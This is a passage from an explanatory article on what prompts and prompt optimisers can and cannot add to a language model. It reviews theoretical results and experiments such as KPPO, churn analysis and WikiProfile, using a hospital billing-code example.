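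Genewein and colleagues tested this on small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) trained on sequences of 100 flips. They then adapted the networks to each target with six-token prompts or by changing weights. They tried all 64 possible hard prompts of six flips, and none was optimal for the single coin. This fits the formula, which gives 2/8 as the closest possible prediction to 0.2 after six flips. A soft prompt of six vectors was optimal, and most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well.

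For the two-coin mixture, neither hard nor soft prompts reached the optimum, and extending the soft prompt to 25 vectors made no difference. Tuning all the weights did reach it, as did tuning the transformer with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights.

The soft-prompt results go somewhat beyond the theory, because a freely tuned vector doesn't correspond to any sequence of coin flips. Soft prompts made an untrained transformer predict almost optimally, though its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. The Bayesian limits apply more directly to optimisers such as GEPA, which write prompts in ordinary tokens.

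### What a prefix changes inside the network

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) studied attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, to try to explain why a prompt would fail where a change of weights succeeds. At each position, an attention layer assigns every visible position a share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. The output is the average of vectors computed from those positions, weighted by the shares.

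Petrov and colleagues studied prefix-tuning, which puts tuned vectors in front of the input at every layer and so can do everything that hard and soft prompts can. Suppose a single prefix vector takes a share α of the attention at some position. If the output there was t, it becomes

α × v + (1 − α) × t,

where v is a fixed vector computed from the prefix. Say the layer gave 60% of its attention to "warfarin", 20% to "ibuprofen" and 20% to the rest of the question. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 30%, 10% and 10%. "Warfarin" still gets three times as much as "ibuprofen", and no prefix can change that ratio within the layer. The prefix can only push the output in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Fine-tuning can change the ratio itself.

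They then trained very small transformers on sequences of ten digits. One learned to sort the digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, while tuning only a prefix gave 0%. The network had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

A second network learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Since nothing in the input indicated which task to do, it scored about 25% or less on each. A tuned prefix raised the score on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. This is a clear case of elicitation, because the network had already learned all four skills and the prefix only had to select one.

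Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a combination the network had never seen, but only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. The counting task was not especially hard, since LoRA reached 92% on it in a four-layer network with exactly as many tuned parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

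The argument about attention holds exactly for a single layer. In a deeper network, the prompt's effect on one layer can change what the next layer attends to, although Petrov and colleagues argue that this is less flexible than fine-tuning. They left open how far the limits apply to large models. Their theory predicts that a model will fail to translate into a language it has never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. Their 40-layer experiment gives some reason to doubt this. A large model has already learned to match words and apply grammar in other languages, and translating from examples may only require it to combine those skills.

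### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

However, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any chosen margin of error, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a very broad class, given a suitable soft prompt for each. The class is the Lipschitz functions, whose output cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes.

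The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. It assigns each function its own prompt, then constructs a transformer that reads the prompt and computes the matching function. With ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, there are 10¹⁰ functions, so a prompt needs ten digits to identify one, as many as it would take to write out the function's ten outputs. The transformer can compute all of these functions, but the prompt has to contain all the information about which one is wanted.

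In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt is a program made of simple instructions, such as "move left on tape A", "write 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell is 0". The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and records each step in its output, so that it can work out the current state. It needs this record because a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot compute some simple functions. If a Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a computer) can compute a function in t steps, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t written steps.

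The finite weights cannot store every computable function, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs, so the transformer must compute new functions from their descriptions. But Qiu and colleagues designed its weights by hand as an interpreter for this programming language. They also assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified attention rule that uses only the highest-scoring positions. Their theorem does not show that pretraining produces such an interpreter.

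Most universality proofs rely on special designs of this kind. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), for example, gets a result for short prompts by replacing the activation function in the transformer's first layer with an unusual one. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that another such construction would need a prompt of length more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short question-and-answer pairs.

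*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. Hsu and Lai calculated prompt vectors that make attention estimate a function at one point by averaging its known values nearby, as a classical statistical method does. This is consistent with the poor results from a random GPT-2, because that experiment depended on a search finding suitable vectors for a deep network, whereas Hsu and Lai constructed theirs for a single layer.

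| Proof | What the weights contribute | What the prompt contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A way to compute each function from its number | The number of the function |
| Qiu and colleagues | An interpreter | A program |
| Hsu and Lai | Random attention weights | Soft vectors that encode the function |

In all three proofs, the prompt supplies the information that distinguishes the wanted function from the others. The proofs therefore do not support the idea that clever wording can get a model to produce a billing code it does not know.

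For a single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues also constructed two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce exactly. Both end in the same token but require different outputs there, and the adjustments a prompt can make for the two are too closely linked to produce both outputs. In experiments on three such pairs, lengthening the prompt eventually stopped reducing the error. Tuning the weights of the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, brought the error almost to zero.

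### How many facts fit in a prompt

An optimiser cannot generally compress the hospital's table of 500 billing codes into a few sentences if the codes are arbitrary. Suppose each code is a random five-digit number and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each code then has as many possible values as a token, so there are as many possible lists of 500 codes as there are prompts of 500 tokens. There are too few prompts much shorter than that to give each list its own, whatever the model's weights. A plain table at ten tokens a line takes 5,000 tokens, so compression could save at most about nine-tenths of its length.

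Soft prompts need a subtler argument, since a vector can take infinitely many values. Meyer and colleagues assumed that a transformer is Lipschitz, so that a tiny change to the prompt causes only a limited change in the output. This holds as long as the vectors stay within a fixed size. Prompts that lie very close together then produce almost the same answers, and only a finite number of prompts are usefully different. That number grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, while the number of distinguishable sets of answers grows exponentially with their total length. If a prompt has p vectors and each question and answer has m tokens, the number of arbitrary pairs it can reliably install is therefore at most

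C × p / m,

where C depends on the transformer and on how precise the answers must be. Beyond this number, the share of possible answer sets that any prompt can produce falls exponentially.

A list of questions and answers already grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so a cleverer encoding can shorten it by at most a constant factor. This limit applies to arbitrary pairs, not to codes that follow a rule.

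Meyer and colleagues also proved that a transformer can memorise only a limited amount from a prompt, however long the prompt is. They present this as a formal explanation of why models do worse with long contexts. But their estimate of the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, which is 768 even in the early model BERT. This makes the estimate far larger than any real table, so the theorem is of little use for predicting when an actual model starts to do worse.

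Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied prompts of ordinary tokens that are very short or very long compared with the answers. A short prompt affects the early part of a long answer, but its influence fades as the model writes more. When the prompt is very long, the question becomes such a small part of the context that the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token.

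Because of the same effect, hard prompts cannot solve every task. For some pairs of questions, the outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, so no fixed transformer can be prompted to produce every possible pair of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. The proof only works if answers can be arbitrarily long. If their length is limited, a transformer designed for those questions can produce every pair.

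Yu and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. That advice suits the billing codes poorly, because the answer is five digits and the table is thousands of tokens long. Assistants also routinely answer different short questions about the same long document. The length at which the prompt drowns out the question depends on the transformer, and the theorem gives no figure for any real model.

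### Finding the best prompt and trusting its score

Even if a good prompt exists, an optimiser may not find it. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult search problems. They start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. For any 3-SAT problem, they construct a transformer and a task for which a sufficiently good prompt exists exactly when the conditions can be satisfied. The result holds even for a task with one question and one answer.

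This is a worst-case result, so good prompts for real models may still often be easy to find. But it is one more reason not to take a failed search as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

A prompt can also score well on its examples and badly on new ones. Let N be the number of examples, L the maximum length of the prompt in tokens and T the size of the vocabulary. Yu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the success rate on the examples differs from the true rate by no more than

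(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt up to that length. They treat the prompt as the adjustable part of the model, in the way that statisticians treat the weights in ordinary training. The longer the prompt, the more ways there are to fit the examples by accident, so N has to grow in proportion to L.

The formula gives an extremely cautious guarantee. For prompts of up to 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping the difference below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 945,000 examples. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including gibberish. Far fewer examples are enough when an optimiser picks the best of 100 prompts, all written without sight of the validation questions. With 300 questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, limits the difference to about 12 points at the same level of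 confidence.

Yu and colleagues also showed that the link between prompt length and sample size is unavoidable in the worst case. They constructed a transformer in which every possible sample has its own prompt that gives the right answers on that sample and fails elsewhere. With 300 examples and the same vocabulary, their formula implies that 113 tokens can produce a gap of 90 points. Ordinary models are not built like this, but a prompt that lists the answers to its training questions fails in much the same way.

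### New facts without new skills

If the clerk pastes the code table into the prompt, the assistant will usually give the right code, even though its weights have never contained the table. This seems to contradict the claim that a prompt cannot teach a model anything substantially new.

During training, models learn to answer from a given text. Training data contain many passages followed by questions, summaries or replies that depend on them. The content changes each time, so memorising one passage does not help much with the next. A model predicts better if it learns to find and use the relevant part of whatever text it has.

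In the Bayesian account, "answer from this document" is a family of tasks with one member for each possible document, just as the training coins formed a family with one member for each chance of heads. Genewein and colleagues note that a coin whose chance of heads never came up in training does not count as substantially new. By the same reasoning, the hospital's table is a new member of a familiar family. The prompt specifies that member by supplying all 500 codes.

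Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor for which this works perfectly. Each of its training sequences begins with a program that specifies the probabilities for the rest of the sequence, so it learns to treat any prefix as such a program. A prompt can then make it match any target in the class, including the even mixture of two coins that the simpler predictor could not match. They call the construction artificial and do not claim that it describes real pretraining. Still, it resembles a language model given a code table, in that the weights hold the ability to interpret the prefix and the prefix supplies the content.

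This is also compatible with the limit on attention. With a prefix of many tokens, the direction of the push depends on how attention is spread across them. A question about telephone assessments can draw attention to one row of the table, and a question about blood tests to another. The prompt gives the network something new to attend to without changing how it attends. Petrov and colleagues accepted that a soft prompt can match fine-tuning if it works as a lookup table from which the model extracts the right entry, but they doubted that real transformers behave this way, partly because developers train them on ordinary tokens. However, GPT-2 got 74% of the arbitrary word labels right with a tuned soft prompt, which suggests that trained models can come fairly close to this behaviour.

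A prompt can therefore provide a fact that the model lacks, as long as the model has the skill to use it. The rule about the letter T needs only two familiar skills, looking up a clinic code and adding a letter. Suppose instead that each code ended in a check digit, calculated from the other digits by a formula. A model that is good at arithmetic could work out the digit if the prompt included the formula, but a small model that often makes arithmetic errors would probably still get many codes wrong.

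The small model might do better if the prompt broke the calculation into simpler steps and had the model write down each result. The transformer designed by Qiu and colleagues builds every computation out of such steps, but it executes each one perfectly. In a real model, errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be correct only about 67% of the time.

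## What happened when prompt optimisers were tried on specialist tasks

If prompt optimisers can only draw out what a model already knows, they should do poorly in fields where the model lacks knowledge. Xu and colleagues tested this on 15 specialist tasks. One is to identify the sentiment of financial text, one is to identify the correct legal holding in a court decision, and 13 are medical: licensing-exam cases (MedQA), the meanings of medical codes (MedConceptsQA) and 11 subjects from medical entrance exams. Two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, did the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, wrote the prompts. Each task had about 150 training, 50 validation and 100 test questions.

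Three existing optimisers (OPRO, APO and PromptAgent) made little difference to average accuracy. Xu and colleagues then built their own, KPPO (Knowledge-Provision-based Prompt Optimization), which writes missing facts into the prompt. It raised the average by more than seven points.

### An optimiser that writes facts into the prompt

KPPO runs the usual loop for 60 rounds, with five training questions in each. DeepSeek-V3 receives the wrong answers with the correct ones, explains each error, names the knowledge the prompt lacks and writes new versions of the prompt that include it.

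The prompt arranges the facts in a tree, with broad topics dividing into narrower ones and single facts at the ends of the branches. On the dental task, for example, the entry on gum surgery grew from isolated descriptions into a classified list of procedures that also covered when not to use them.

KPPO tests each new version of the prompt on the ten most recent training questions. It keeps only those that produce more correct answers than their parent did, and ranks them by net improvement. Ties go to the version that changed fewer outcomes, because an added fact can also turn right answers wrong. After the last round, KPPO picks the surviving prompt that scores best on the validation questions.

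Prompts grow as facts accumulate, so an optional pruning step finds topics with too many entries directly beneath them and has DeepSeek-V3 merge or remove some of those entries. Pruning removed 30% to 50% of the facts. It cut token use by 21.7% for Llama and 29.0% for Qwen, and lowered their accuracy by 2.9 and 2.1 points respectively.

| Method | Llama, all 15 tasks (%) | Qwen, all 15 tasks (%) | Llama, MedConceptsQA (%) | Qwen, MedConceptsQA (%) |
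|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 60.1 | 57.5 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 58.4 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| APO | 61.1 | 55.9 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| PromptAgent | 60.8 | 58.4 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| PromptAgent, 60 rounds | 59.3 | 58.9 | 28.3 | 50.0 |
| Similar training questions added | 58.5 | 53.0 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Web search results added | 61.9 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| KPPO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 53.3 |

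On average, KPPO scored 7.5 points higher than the unoptimised prompt on Llama and 7.4 points higher on Qwen. The headline figure of about 6 points compares it with the best of the older optimisers. The gain doesn't depend on one unusual task, since Llama's average still rises by 6.3 points without MedConceptsQA and neither model's score fell on any task.

Each task has about 100 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two of these 15-task averages is about 1.8 points. KPPO's gain is about four times that. OPRO, APO and PromptAgent gained 1.4 points or less on Llama, which could easily be due to chance.

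Every method also gave the task model a clear standard instruction for each task, so much of what an optimiser usually adds, such as an explanation of the task and the expected answer format, was already there. This helps to explain why the older methods gained so little, and it is mild evidence that wording was not the main problem.

### Were the facts missing from the weights?

Xu and colleagues conclude that KPPO filled gaps in the models' knowledge. They support this partly with a measure they call learning gain:

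learning gain = (1/|P|) Σᵢ (1/|Bᵢ|) Σ [f(pᵢ, x, y) − f(pᵢ₋₁, x, y)]

Here pᵢ is the prompt after round i, |P| is the number of rounds, and Bᵢ is the batch of training questions in that round. The function f is 1 if the task model gives the correct answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise. If a revision raises the number of correct answers on a batch of five questions from three to four, the learning gain for that round is 0.2. KPPO averaged 28.3%, compared with 10.5% for PromptAgent and 7.5% for APO.

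The optimiser could score well on this measure by copying answers into the prompt, because it has just seen those questions with their answers. KPPO also selects its prompts partly on the same questions. Its prompts gained 28 points per round on questions the optimiser had just seen, but only 7.5 points over the whole search on Llama's test questions. So most of the improvements from each revision either applied only to its batch of questions or were lost later.

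Nobody checked whether Llama and Qwen already held the facts that KPPO added, so some of the errors it fixed may have been failures to recall them. The result is good evidence that writing domain facts into a prompt can help a small model, but not that the model lacked them.

It is also unclear where the added facts came from. The training questions seem to have supplied much of the information needed for MedConceptsQA. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 28.3% to 46.7% when Xu and colleagues gave it the most similar training questions and their answers with each test question. Doing the same barely helped on the dental task (47.0% to 47.5%), where KPPO reached 58.6%, so DeepSeek-V3's own knowledge is a more likely source there. But KPPO's prompts also contained advice on how to reason, which may have drawn out facts that Llama already had.

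Two further experiments would have helped to separate these possibilities. One would measure how well DeepSeek-V3 answers the test questions by itself, and the other would test Llama with prompts it wrote itself.

The choice of training questions may also have made the task easier. Xu and colleagues selected questions similar to the test questions, so a fact that answers one of the training questions is more likely to answer a test question as well. A hospital can't choose its training examples this way, because it doesn't know what its staff will ask.

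The rule for selecting prompts also mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared three versions on six of the tasks, where unoptimised Llama averages 53.0%. KPPO averaged 56.2% when it scored candidates on the full validation set, as most optimisers do. It averaged 57.4% when it scored them on the ten recent questions without the tie-break, and 62.5% with the tie-break.

Xu and colleagues argue that selection on the full validation set rewards superficial patterns. They report that it produced prompts with fewer facts than KPPO's usual rule did, and that 83.4% of those facts were accurate, compared with 92.5% under the usual rule. Five points is still a large effect for a tie-break that only decides between prompts with equal scores on ten questions. Some of it may be random variation, and Xu and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs.

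### Sixty questions about medical codes

KPPO's largest gain was on MedConceptsQA, which Xu and colleagues treat as a stand-in for new fields in which a model has no knowledge. Llama started at 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. However, every score on this task is a multiple of 1/60, so the test probably had 60 questions rather than 100. If so, KPPO raised Llama's score from 17 correct answers to 31.

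The 95% margin of error on 31 out of 60 is about 13 points either way. The improvement is probably real, but if we treat the two scores as independent, its true size could be anywhere from about 6 to 40 points.

Smaller differences on this task mean little. On Qwen, PromptAgent reached 50.0% with 60 rounds, two questions short of KPPO's 53.3%, and web search equalled KPPO. Xu and colleagues class PromptAgent as a method that only elicits knowledge. Either it drew out knowledge of medical codes that Qwen already had, which would undermine the claim that the knowledge was absent, or its error feedback added new facts to the prompt, which would undermine the classification.

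In one published example, the question is about the American procedure code 03190Z, and KPPO added a note to the prompt that the suffix "0Z" means the procedure used no device. This is slightly wrong, because each position in the code has its own meaning. The 0 in fifth place stands for open surgery, and only the Z in sixth place means "no device". The note is enough to get codes ending in 0Z right, but the model could not learn from it that a code ending in 3Z also involves no device.

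The example also shows that these codes follow rules, so a gain on MedConceptsQA isn't evidence that an optimiser could help with arbitrary codes, such as the hospital's.

Another example is RealSeal, a sealer that dentists use in root canals. KPPO's prompt grouped it with urethane-based sealers in round 25, and by round 50 described it as epoxy-based and free of urethane. Xu and colleagues present this change as self-correction. But RealSeal is based on methacrylate resin, not epoxy, so the change appears to have made the prompt less accurate.

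An optimiser selects a prompt by its score on a set of questions, so a false statement can survive if it doesn't lower that score. KPPO's prompts for Llama contained about 57 pieces of domain knowledge on average. If 92.5% are accurate, about four in each prompt are not. That would be a reason for a hospital to have a pharmacist read an optimised prompt before anyone uses it, however well it scores.

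### Counting the answers that changed

Average accuracy also hides how many answers a new prompt changes. Suppose one revision of the hospital's prompt corrects two answers and leaves the others alone, while another corrects ten and spoils eight. Both gain two questions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count these changes separately. A recovery is a question that turns from wrong to right, a regression is one that turns from right to wrong, and churn is the sum of the two. The first revision has a churn of 2 and the second a churn of 18. (KPPO's tie-break is, in these terms, a preference for low churn.)

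Mitra and Mahmud built an optimiser that tells the model writing the prompts which answers a new prompt fixed and which it broke. GPT-5 wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini in up to three rounds. The tasks were redacting private details from requests, following precise output rules, deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law, solving AIME mathematics problems, and answering questions in six subjects from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams.

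| Task | Task model | Before (%) | After (%) | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7 | 71.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Redacting private details | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 65.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Output rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9 | 66.7 | 12 | 2 |
| Output rules | GPT-4o-mini | 40.5 | 45.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4 | 73.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 69.4 | 8 | 9 |
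| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 81.0 | 83.3 | 17 | 8 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 75.1 | 77.2 | 31 | 23 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3 | 50.0 | 3 | 4 |

If a new prompt only changed borderline answers at random, recoveries and regressions would be about equally common. An exact test of that assumption gives a p-value below the usual 5% threshold in only two of the nine rows, GPT-4.1 Mini on redaction and GPT-4.1 Mini on output rules. The differences in the other seven rows could be due to chance.

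Randomness in the model's output explains few of the changes in outcome. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 output-rule questions, one outcome changed, whereas ten changed after a rewrite. The wording evidently affected many answers, but it often did as much harm as good.

The two clear gains came on tasks where the model needed better instructions, not more facts. On the task of following output rules, the starting prompt was only "Answer the user's request." The optimised prompt told GPT-4.1 Mini to list every constraint, plan an answer that met them all, and check counts and formats before finishing. Scores rose by only about two points on MMLU, where errors are more likely to come from missing facts.

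The knowledge-gap explanation predicts this pattern, but two other causes are also plausible. The models already scored 75% to 81% on MMLU, which left less room for improvement. Mitra and Mahmud also forbade GPT-5 to reuse the scenario of any question it had seen and told it to prefer general rules, whereas GEPA's meta-prompt includes a request for niche facts. An optimiser told not to copy details probably won't supply many isolated facts, even when the task model needs them.

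### Gains that shrink on new questions

Seventeen of Mitra and Mahmud's runs ended with an edited prompt, counting each MMLU subject separately. In these runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions, so about a third of the validation gain did not carry over. Without MMLU, the gains were 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on the test. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation did worse on the test.

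The largest gap between validation and test gains came from a hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini that set out a six-step legal procedure. It raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but raised the number of correct test answers only from 35 to 36 out of 49. A developer who saw only the validation result would have thought the prompt had taught the model a lot of law.

In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the optimiser, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave GPT-5 the test questions as feedback. Accuracy on the 64 hearsay test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when they were kept hidden, but reached 95.3%, or 14 more correct answers, when they were supplied.

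An answer key for 64 yes-or-no questions contains at most 64 bits, so four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle hold all of it. Even without copying any answers, GPT-5 could have written legal distinctions that happened to suit those 64 cases.

Tests for copied text may miss this. Mitra and Mahmud searched the 19 prompts from their main runs for eight-word sequences that also appeared in the benchmarks. They found matches in three prompts, all of them generic phrases, but they point out that the check can't detect a paraphrase.

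Financial tasks give a more mixed picture. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1. In the SAGE method, several agents write and run code to find patterns in the errors before proposing changes. A simpler method generates random variations from a summary of the errors.

On FiNER, where a model sorts financial entities into fine-grained categories, SAGE had the highest training accuracy but scored 76.5% on the test, against 77.5% for the simpler method and 70.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 without optimisation. SAGE kept adding rules for telling categories apart, and its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens, while the simpler method's levelled off at about 3,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute SAGE's weaker result on new questions to those extra rules. The gap between the two methods is only about four of the 441 test questions, but SAGE's longer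 prompt gave it no advantage on the test.

The gains were much larger on a task that involves turning descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to between 85.5% and 86.5%, depending on the search method. The prompts may have supplied missing rules, but the result fits equally well if they mainly clarified what the grader would accept. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeek-V3.1 already knew the rules.

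They also used SAGE on a live mental-health chatbot, where selection by score caused a similar problem. In each of eight cycles, they tested up to three new prompts on real users and adopted the one with the best next-day retention, provided it passed safety checks and beat the current prompt. The measured gains totalled 29.4%. But each winner had probably won partly by luck, and correcting for this reduced the total to 13.2%.

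The gain can vanish if the selection set is small. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check AI-written clinical notes for omissions. Their main measure is how often a model scores a note lower when a fact is missing than when it is present, with ties counted as half, so chance is 50%. They used GEPA to optimise prompts for two kinds of checker, used 20 consultations to decide which candidate prompts to keep, and tested the winners on 47 others.

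For a checker that looks for one fact at a time, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on the 47 new ones. The 5.2-point gain was not statistically significant. For a checker that reads the whole note at once, the gain on new consultations was 0.4 points, far less than the variation between runs.

### Errors that extra facts would not fix

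Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these failures, because the checker has the full consultation transcript in its context. Fox and colleagues found that one prompt from an earlier GEPA search sensibly told the checker to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note, but it scored only 54.6%. They had run it with no reasoning before the answer and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which left too little room to carry out the procedure.

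With a larger reasoning budget, the same prompt scored 66.9%. In a larger test, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes, while the best of eight simple checkers without a reasoning budget flagged 8.3% and 6.5% respectively. An optimiser that tried this prompt only under the original, smaller budget would have rejected a good procedure, and the failure would have looked like a limit of the model's ability.

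Chess tests skill, because the prompt already contains the position and every legal move. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models. Four of the models solved significantly more of the 559 test puzzles with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.30% to 33.87% of puzzles solved.

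Few of the gains were on puzzles rated above 2,200, and the optimised prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of moves in actual play. The larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote instructions for four of the six optimisers, solves 55.4% of the puzzles. Its instructions evidently could not convey most of that skill, which supports the distinction between giving a model information and giving it an ability.

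Chance alone does not explain the chess gains. Of the 43 combinations of model and optimiser that produced a changed prompt, 14 passed a 5% significance test, when about two would be expected by chance. But the prompts do not seem to have worked mainly by supplying chess knowledge. Flash Lite's best prompts averaged only 930 characters, about 78% of which were examples. When Lesort and colleagues gave one of these prompts to seven other models, five did worse. General chess knowledge should have helped at least the weaker players, so the prompt was more likely tuned to Flash Lite specifically.

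Examples can also worsen the performance of the model an optimiser selects them for. One optimiser that adds solved puzzles to the prompt lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.72% to 23.20%. Luna had solved many of those puzzles with the original prompt, so it already had the ability it needed.

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) had GPT-4o-mini optimise its own prompts with a version of PE2, so no larger model could add facts. Its average accuracy over six sets of 200 questions was between 74.0% and 74.3%, compared with 74.5% without optimisation. Adding solved examples to the prompt instead raised it to between 75.8% and 78.3%.

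On the set that tests factual claims, the self-written prompts scored between 79.5% and 81.5%, compared with 80.5% at the start. Examples raised the score to as much as 86.5%. The knowledge-gap explanation predicts this, since a model can't write facts it doesn't have. However, the optimiser also gained little on arithmetic and navigation, where missing facts should matter much less. A weak prompt writer with only three rounds would also produce these results. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best method and the runner-up on any set where they could compare them.

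An optimiser can also damage answers to questions that the model finds easy. Gong and Wen compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) to see which edits accompanied gains and losses. On mathematics, revisions that added general reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" did 10.3 points worse than other revisions. On logic tasks, edits that asked for short or simple answers did 8.3 points worse. Both figures are adjusted for differences in the earlier prompt, such as its length and number of examples.

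The models initially averaged 97% on the mathematics questions, so most new errors must have been on questions they could already answer. These results do not prove that the reminders caused the losses, because optimisers may add such reminders when a prompt is already doing badly, and most of the mathematics effect came from a single dataset. None of the tasks needed specialist knowledge, so the study does not show how often missing facts hold a model back. But it is a reason to test the instructions in a specialist prompt separately from its facts. Unhelpful reminders from the optimiser could lower the score of the hospital's prompt even if its table of billing codes were correct.

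## How often the model holds the fact but fails to produce it

The KPPO experiment did not show whether Llama and Qwen lacked the facts supplied in their prompts or only failed to recall them. Calderon and colleagues tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts, though these were taken from Wikipedia and not from medicine or law. The strongest models had encoded nearly all of the facts but failed to produce about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Many errors that look like missing knowledge may therefore be recall failures, which a better prompt could in principle correct.

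### Five profiles of a fact

A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it in its original passage, and as known if the model answers all four ordinary questions about it. Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge both with and without reasoning, meaning intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. They tested encoding only without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored. Each fact then falls under one of five profiles.

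| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | Warfarin is a blood thinner |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | An interaction the assistant mentions only after listing what each drug does |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning | A warning the assistant can complete in a leaflet but does not give when asked |
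| Encoding failure | No | No | An arbitrary billing code |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | A national procedure code the assistant works out from the meaning of each character |

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each fact. For example, one passage describes how three former members of Friends Again and a bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money, and stops just before the bassist's name. A model that has encoded the fact should continue with Bobby Paterson. Another version of the passage ends in a direct question. Two questions without the passage ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. Two more reverse the relation and ask which band Paterson formed with the others. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

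Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, with web searches to remove questions with more than one right answer. GPT-5 regraded a sample of 4,160 responses, and its grades matched Gemini's on 98.2% of them.

### Encoded facts that models did not recall

The table gives the share of facts in each of four profiles. The fifth, inference without encoding, accounts for 1% or less of facts in all of these models.

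| Model | Direct recall (%) | Recall with thinking (%) | Recall failure (%) | Encoding failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
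| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

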